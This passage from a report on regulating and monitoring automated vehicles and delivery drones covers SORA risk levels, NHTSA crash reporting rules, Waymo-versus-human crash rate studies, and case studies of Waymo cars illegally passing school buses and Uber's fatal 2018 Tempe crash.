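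Each level also has a target rate for losing control of the drone, which is once in 1,000 flight hours at level III and once in 10,000 at level IV. Even at the stricter rate, a site as busy as the one Amazon planned in College Station could lose control of a drone about every 85 days. Most of those events would hurt nobody, because the parachute would slow the drone and roofs would shelter people.

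**Containment.** The operator must also show that the drone won't fly off into a more crowded area. The assessor looks at everywhere the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which for this drone means anywhere within 5.4 km. A football stadium within that distance can lead to much stricter requirements for the system that ends the flight, even if the planned route never goes near the stadium.

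An advantage of SORA over the UN road rules is that two assessors with the same map should get nearly the same level. But its population density bands are coarse. One extra resident can move a route from the band below 5,000 people per square kilometre to the next, while densities of 600 and 4,900 get the same score. The method also measures only danger, not noise.

### What waiting costs

All these procedures take time, and people die on the roads while regulators deliberate. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the strongest argument against waiting. It compares releasing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across hundreds of possible futures. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short run, and in all of them in the long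 run. In some, the difference was more than half a million American lives.

The result follows from two features of the model. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers save some lives in every year that a stricter policy would keep them off the road. Experience on the road also improves later versions, so waiting for better cars delays their development.

The weak point is the 10%, because nobody can show before release that a car is that much safer than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock's calculation from the year before, scaled to a 10% margin, implies that showing it would take about 35 billion miles of driving. A regulator who sets out to approve a car that is 10% safer may approve one that is 10% more dangerous, and wouldn't find out from the deaths for years.

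The number of lives at stake also depends on the size of the fleet. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering 500 million miles a year would be involved in about 5.5 deaths. Taxis that were 10% safer would prevent roughly one death every two years, and taxis that were 80% safer would prevent more than four a year. A national fleet would multiply either figure by thousands. A short delay to a small pilot therefore leads directly to few deaths, but it would lead to many more if it also delayed the larger deployments that follow.

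Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Imagine that 100 people die under human driving, 80 of them inside vehicles and 20 on foot or on bicycles. With automated cars, 64 die inside vehicles and 26 outside. Total deaths have fallen by 10%, but deaths outside the cars have risen by 30%, and many of those people would never have ordered a ride. Kalra and Groves counted total deaths, so this outcome would be a success in their model, but it would fail the British draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

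The public's patience also matters. Uber halted its road tests after the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Cruise, a General Motors company, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis the following year. If one company's early release turns a country against the technology, it may cause a longer delay than a cautious regulator would have. This risk is hard to model, and companies' opponents can exaggerate it as easily as companies can exaggerate the number of lives they'll save.

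This supports releasing vehicles a few at a time rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Gradual release keeps most of the learning that Kalra and Groves valued and exposes fewer people to a mistake. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, similarly called the UN rules a beginning and operational experience the true test. A first permit might cover 50 cars and exclude streets with schools at drop-off time. It should state which results would open those streets to the cars and which would close other streets to them.

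## Watching vehicles in service

Once a service has its permit, the operator sees what the vehicle's sensors and computers recorded, while everyone else sees what the vehicle did in the street or the air. Both views are incomplete. If a taxi passes 40 centimetres from a cyclist, the cyclist knows that the pass was close but not why, and the company's log may contain an exact measurement of the gap, or nothing if the cameras missed the cyclist.

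### Who holds which record

| Signal | Who has the record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Operator, police, federal and state regulators | Dangerous driving that hit nobody |
| Near misses and hard braking | Operator | People and objects that the sensors failed to detect |
| Traffic violations | Police, owners of roadside and bus cameras, operator | Streets with no officer or camera; signs that the car misread |
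| Blocked roads and emergency scenes | Fire crews, bus companies, city traffic staff | Delays that nobody wrote down |
| Remote-assistance requests | Operator; California's regulator receives totals | Times when the car should have asked for help and didn't |
| Complaints | City hotlines, operator, federal regulator | People who don't know where to complain |
| Insurance claims | Insurers and operator | Harm for which nobody claims; claims still in dispute |

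Road blockages are the most poorly recorded incidents, although cities care about them a great deal. The federal reporting order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a taxi that delays a fire engine without causing a crash.

The records are most useful when a regulator can compare two of the same event. A regulator who suspects that a fleet passes cyclists too closely could take 50 complaints that give a time and place, and ask the company for its log of each incident. If the log shows a wide gap or no cyclist, footage from the cyclist's own camera may show which account is wrong. A count of complaints is much less informative, because it rises with the size of the fleet and with news coverage.

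### What American companies must report

The main public record of crashes comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the ADS was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

A company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if:

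- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car;
- an airbag went off; or
- a vehicle needed towing.

Other crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, the company must still report if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. So if another driver scrapes a taxi and does $600 of damage, no report is due. The earlier versions covered any contact, so a fall in the count after June 2025 wouldn't show that the taxis had improved.

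In other respects the order is broad. It covers a collision between two other cars if someone alleges that a driverless taxi caused it by braking sharply, even if the taxi touched neither car. A news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, five days later.

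A typical monthly report is short. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a Waymo car that was waiting in a queue at a red light in Orlando in February 2026 when a passenger car hit it from behind. Readers can learn the lane and direction of travel, but not the street.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the written narrative. They have to justify each request, and the agency can refuse. All three are among the items outside investigators most need. Without the version, they can't tell whether a series of similar crashes began with a software update.

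NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. The agency wrote it to find defects, and one bad crash can reveal a defect without any mileage data. Anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source.

### Why drone events go uncounted

American drone operators have a similar duty to report, but the threshold is higher. Under the FAA's rules for small drones, the remote pilot must report an accident within 10 days if it seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Operators must also notify the NTSB at once of a death or serious injury, or of substantial damage to a drone that holds an airworthiness approval. European law exempts the simplest drones from occurrence reporting unless someone is seriously injured or a crewed aircraft is involved.

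A small drone that loses power and drops onto an empty lawn may leave no public record, even though the next one could land on a child. If a company lost one drone in every 10,000 flights, it would lose 100 in a million flights. If all of them came down on grass, the public count of accidents could be zero.

Near misses are even harder to count. A helicopter pilot who never sees the drone can't report it, and a pilot who does report one may have seen a balloon or a bird. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, but few identify the drone. NASA runs a confidential reporting system that accepts accounts from drone pilots. These accounts are useful for learning what went wrong, but because they are voluntary, they don't reliably show how often incidents happen.

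Drone companies also publish delivery counts rather than flight hours. European regulators set target rates for loss of control of a drone per flight hour, but outsiders cannot check whether an operator meets them. Operators could easily fix this by publishing their hours and a list of every flight that ended somewhere unplanned, because their logs already contain both.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

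Comparing the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for both. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles in enough detail, so the main studies are all about Waymo.

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile, and comparing one with the other can mislead. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A taxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if an analyst compares its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The studies below count crashed vehicles.

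*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. It compares the company's federal crash reports with police records from the places where Waymo operates. The study leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Regardless of fault, Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

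Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers, adjusted for the postal districts where Waymo drives. A liability claim alleges that the insured vehicle's side should pay, so it is closer to a measure of blame than a crash report is. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

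The 92% reduction comes from two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. Because two is such a small count, the true long-run figure could be as high as 7.2 claims, but even that would be 72% below the benchmark. A trade association for American insurers still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

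Waymo's own latest data cover 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and use much the same method as the 56.7-million-mile study. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
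|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the other vehicle hits the Waymo. A careful driver can prevent some of these by braking earlier and more gently, but nobody can prevent all of them.

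### One ratio, recomputed

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police in 49.957 million miles. Human drivers were involved in police-reported crashes 900,509 times in 221,992 million miles.

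Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% fewer

To get a 95% range, multiply and divide the ratio by:

e^(1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/900,509)) = 1.28

The result is a range of 0.25 to 0.40, the same as Teoh and colleagues published, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 64, so adding another billion miles of human driving would hardly narrow the range.

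That range accounts for chance but not for the judgement of the three researchers, who read every narrative and decided which crashes a person would have reported. Waymo had filed 372 relevant reports about cars with no driver, and the result depends heavily on how many of them are counted.

| Reports counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those judged reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
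| Also those judged "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Also 16% of the rest | 113 | 2.27 | 44% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 84% higher |

The third row uses the study's finding that, across all companies, police were involved in some way in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable. The last row isn't a fair comparison, since people seldom report a scraped bumper, but it explains how a critic and a company can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Waymo would be no better than human drivers if the researchers had misjudged about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

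Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, though that difference could be chance. Waymo cars were in crashes with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human drivers, but that ratio is based on only three crashes and its range runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In the larger company data set, which is better evidence here, the rate of crashes with cyclists appears lower than for human drivers.

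### What the data can say about deaths

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4,895 fatal involvements, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's mileage is too small to show that its cars have a lower rate. At the human rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, zero crashes over that distance rules out only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

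Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Its percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark of about 58. At most three crashes were therefore fatal. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were the same as that of human drivers, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

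The evidence on serious injuries is much firmer. Three crashes against 58 is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. A fleet that prevents most serious injuries very probably prevents deaths too, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on the simulator being realistic, which is difficult for testers to show.

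### The dispute over the benchmark

**Company-held data.** Waymo supplies its own mileage, writes its own crash narratives and employs most of the researchers behind the largest studies. However, anyone can download its crash list, mileage and benchmark counts, and a company that hides a crash from NHTSA risks a penalty. That penalty does not cover the mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

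Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found evidence that the companies' narratives can mislead readers. Jang used a language model to code the crash reports of every American operator, then compared the results with other fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model's coding of the narrative matched in only seven. Among crashes in which the form named a police agency, 46% had narratives that didn't mention the police and were classified by the model as not reportable. Teoh and colleagues also relied largely on the narratives, so their count of 64 may be somewhat low.

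Jang's own comparison uses the share of crashes of each type, so it doesn't need mileage. The share of single-vehicle crashes among automated vehicles was roughly a fifth to a half of the share among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. This method can't show that a fleet crashes less often, but the pattern agrees with the studies that measure crash rates.

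Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that the average human driver is far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, noting that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than people, since the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right, but none of these comparisons uses Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. The insurance study's comparison with newer cars comes closest to a stricter benchmark, but it only raises the standard of the vehicle and not that of the driver.

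Professional drivers would be another natural benchmark for driverless taxis, but Waymo says no public data cover these drivers across enough kinds of crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare early driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, using company and state records. At that point, however, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles, and Cruise about 750,000.

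**Streets and unreported crashes.** These two criticisms are easier to judge together, by comparing the injury benchmarks city by city. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police records. The third column shows their figure divided by 0.68, to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS benchmark | IIHS, adjusted | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
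|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

After the adjustment, the two benchmarks are nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Much of that difference is probably due to geography, because Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars spend their time, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a taxi downtown meets more hazards than a commuter in a suburb, but it makes the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

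With the adjusted IIHS benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 64% in San Francisco and between 66% and 75% in the other three cities. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly. Waymo seems to have fewer injury crashes with either benchmark, but the reduction is about two-thirds or nine-tenths depending on which is used.

Some differences in road mix remain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, where injuries are less likely, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), points out that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, despite Waymo's radar and lidar. Without figures for miles driven in the dark, that share doesn't show that Waymo drives worse at night, since a taxi may work more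 evenings than most people drive.

Empty taxis lower the injury rate in driverless crashes because they have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty. Across all operators, Jang found injuries in 66% of the more serious crashes of human-driven vehicles and 28% of those of driverless ones. Counting only taxis with someone on board raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. Towing is a worse measure of severity, because operators tow taxis that can't restart their own software. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which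 the other vehicle did.

Finally, an injury rate per mile doesn't account for how many miles are driven. A taxi with one-fifth of the human injury rate could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip replaces no car miles, so its risk is mostly extra.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No one outside the other companies can calculate comparable crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and 50 involving Cruise, including those with a safety driver. Without the number of miles driven, these counts don't show how safe either company's vehicles were.

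Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles with no one supervising by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网. At the IIHS human rate, people would have had one or two reportable crashes over that distance, so almost any result could be due to luck. People would have had about 41 over the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December. That is enough for a useful comparison, but Tesla would first have to publish those miles by city and month and separate the ones with a human supervisor. Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* describes more crashes from Tesla's service there, but a list of crashes alone can't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's on the same streets.

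The public record for China is even thinner. The American order covers only American roads, and there appears to be no Chinese equivalent that outsiders can download. Baidu has said that its taxis' rate of insurance claims is one-fourteenth that of human drivers, but it has not released the full set of claims, mileage and benchmark data needed to repeat the calculation.

### How a good average hides a recurring fault

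Waymo's data imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. If one software fault had caused 20 more, each injuring a child getting off a school bus, the total would be 202 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 80%. That change is too small for someone reading only the overall figure to notice, even though most parents would want the service stopped because of the fault.

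A fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't affect the average. A taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child hasn't crashed, so the federal order doesn't require a report. Cameras on the buses revealed that problem.

Most of Waymo's published comparisons combine every software version since the service began, which can also hide a fault in a new one. If a new version doubled the injury rate, it would cause about 13 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles instead of 6.7. The extra six or seven would barely change a total of 182. Counted separately, 13 would be a clear warning, because a version with the old rate would have that many or more only about 2% of the time. Waymo's cars cover 10 million miles in less than a month, so a company or regulator that counted crashes by version could learn of the problem within weeks. Outsiders can't do this while the version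 stays confidential.

### Do leading indicators predict injuries?

A leading indicator is an event, such as a near miss, that may predict later harm. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so they could reveal a fault much sooner, but only if they predict injuries.

For human drivers, there is reasonable evidence that some indicators are linked to crash risk. The evidence is strongest for speed. Across many countries, a 1% rise in average speed goes with roughly a 4% rise in fatal crashes, and the physics of braking and impact explains why. The evidence on near misses comes mostly from studies that put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. In the best-known study, which Virginia Tech ran with 100 cars in the early 2000s, researchers recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Later analyses found that drivers and situations with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes.

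The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varied greatly by type, however. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead led to 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes, about 25 to one. Single-vehicle events, such as a car running off the road, led to 48 near-crashes and 24 crashes, or two to one. A company that reported only its total near misses would mostly be reporting sharp braking behind other cars, and could miss a rise in events far more likely to end in a crash. Few of the crashes caused injuries, so the study is weaker evidence about injury crashes.

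It is less certain that any of this applies to an ADS. Human near misses often come from inattention, which can just as easily cause a crash the next time. Software might brake late but reliably, producing many near misses and few crashes, or it might hit a person it never detected, with no near miss beforehand. Hard braking is also ambiguous. The car may have detected a hazard late or misidentified a plastic bag as one, and a false alarm can still cause a crash if somebody is close behind.

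No published study appears to have shown that near misses, violations or remote-assistance requests in a driverless fleet predict its later injuries. Waymo probably has enough data to test this. It could count each kind of event by neighbourhood for six months, then check whether the neighbourhoods with the most events had more injury crashes per mile over the next six months. Waymo's whole published record contains fewer than 200 injury crashes, so the test might also have to include minor collisions or crashes in which an airbag deployed.

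Even before someone does this, a regulator has good reason to act on some indicators. Driving past a stopped school bus or speeding in a school zone is bad behaviour whatever it predicts. Hard braking and requests for help are better treated as reasons to look at the video, because a company that has to keep those numbers low could make its cars brake too gently or ask for help too late.

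## Why vehicles that passed their tests still misbehave

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had judged the software ready for release, and its fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The case is unusually well documented because Waymo had to explain the fault to NHTSA in writing and cameras on the buses recorded many of the violations.

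### How a change in prediction sent cars past school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a product, gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars failed to stop.

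On 20 August 2025, Waymo released new software for its fifth-generation ADS, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users were about to do. The ADS also had an older feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Together they produced the fault:

1. A school bus stopped with its red lights flashing, and the Waymo car slowed or stopped for it, as it should.
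2. The new prediction software sometimes led the ADS to conclude that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. To stop impeding it, the ADS drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

This can happen without either part looking faulty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the older feature moves the car whenever the ADS puts the chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle above 50%. For a bus loading children, the old prediction software puts that chance at 20% and the new software puts it at 60%, so the car now drives past the bus. Yet the older feature has not changed, and the new software may still be better at predicting what buses do in general.

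The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then carried on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car left a side street on the right of a stopped bus, halted, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal inquiry on 17 October. Neither document makes clear whether these were one event or two.

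Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing school buses more often, and identified the cause. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule. It reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. In rulebook terms, the correction changed a ranking, so that the ADS no longer put the duty to get out of the way above the duty to stay still for a school bus.

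Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company reported no collisions and linked the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November.

### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had a higher count. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), its lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

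Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the correction, because the rollout took until 17 November. But the violations continued after that date. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January. The article also reported that Atlanta's public schools knew of six cases there.

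Waymo's 12 citations and the district's 19 violations don't measure the same thing. Waymo counted only the citations it attributed to the conflict between prediction and priority vehicles. At least seven of the district's cases fall outside that group. Some probably happened after 14 November, and others may have had a different cause.

Two signs suggest a different cause. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that some cars did not stop at all before passing, according to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh. That differs from a car that stops, then passes because its software determines that it is in the way. The November software also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so Waymo evidently saw more to improve.

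### A four-hour trial with seven buses

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and for four hours the staff did whatever Waymo asked. Afterwards, Hafezizadeh said, there were "another two or three violations".

Waymo described the session to FOX 7 Austin as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The session may have been useful for collecting pictures of flashing lights, but it could not have shown that the cars were now safe around school buses.

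Suppose each car approached a bus every two minutes, for a total of 240 approaches in four hours. By the rule of three, 240 approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 80. The real rate was probably much lower. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses a week in Austin and illegally passed 1.5 of them, *unrepaired* cars would have had about a 70% chance of completing all 240 approaches without a failure. A staged test might also leave out whatever triggered the fault, such as another vehicle whose movements led the ADS to conclude that it was in the way.

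### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, but it gives the order of events:

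1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car, travelling in the Waymo's direction, passed the bus in the outside lane.
5. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.
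7. The car behind the Waymo followed it.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them. Nobody was hurt.

The November correction couldn't have prevented this, because the car stopped properly and then acted on a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave that answer. The video may have been poor, or the lights may have looked dark at the moment the worker checked. The worker may also have seen four cars drive past the bus and assumed it was safe to go.

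The wording of the question may also have made a mistake more likely. It combines two questions, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a single "No" doesn't show which one the worker was answering. A wrong "Yes" only makes an empty car wait perhaps another 30 seconds, but a wrong "No" can send it towards a child. A safer design would therefore let one "Yes" hold the car but require two people to answer "No" before releasing it. If each worker were wrong once in 200 times, both would be wrong about once in 40,000 times, provided their mistakes were independent, which they wouldn't be if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

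In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked what role remote assistance played around school buses and under what criteria it could let a car proceed. A Senate investigation later raised wider concerns about how driverless car companies use remote assistance workers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

#### Were human drivers any better?

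The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street support Waymo's argument that people also drive badly around school buses. The company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' record was much worse than people's, perhaps ten times worse.

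The district's cameras allow a rough comparison with human drivers. They record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so perhaps 3,500 by mid-January, and Waymo cars accounted for 24. Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if about one in every 150 vehicles meeting Austin's school buses was a Waymo. The fleet was a tiny part of the city's traffic, so the true share was surely smaller, and Waymo's cars probably did worse than people per encounter. Calculating how much worse requires the number of times they met a stopped bus, which NHTSA requested for every vehicle in its December letter but Waymo has not published.

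Waymo replied to CBS News by citing its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That figure may well be right, but a parent asking about school buses needs the rate for encounters with them.

### The inquiry that NHTSA reopened

The violations continued after January. On 25 March 2026, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB added the event to its investigation.

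On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. It will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, Claims Journal reported.

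Most of the incidents happened after the correction, so the violations had not stopped. This doesn't by itself prove that the correction did nothing, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before. Outsiders can't calculate how far the rate fell because the total number of incidents is confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing and news reports. If true, this is encouraging, because school was in session for about four and a half months between the start of April and early November. If Waymo had still been getting one citation a month on average, the chance of getting none in that time would have been about 1%.

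But a lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of violations. Waymo's first known event produced no citation, and Koopman pointed out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while cases in Atlanta were reported only if somebody saw them. Waymo could check for uncited violations by comparing its logs of every encounter with a stopped bus against the bus's record of when its stop arm was out.

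### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

The car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was a test car with a safety driver, so it had not passed a release test. The crash is still informative because investigators reconstructed the system's decisions almost moment by moment.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Herzberg, the pedestrian, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing.

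The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. The car could have stopped in about a quarter of that distance. But Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings, Smart Cities Dive reported, and it kept switching its label for her between categories such as "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each new label reset the record of her movement, which the software needed to work out that she was walking into the car's path.

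About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round the woman as if she were a stationary object. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan. The car was travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) with 1.2 seconds left.

Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. The system waited another second before it alerted the safety driver and began to slow gently. The braking arithmetic from the Santa Monica case also gives the effect of that delay. At 40 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If Uber's car had braked at once at 7 m/s², it would have slowed to roughly 10 mph by the time it reached Herzberg. After a one-second wait, even full braking would have slowed it only to about 37 mph.

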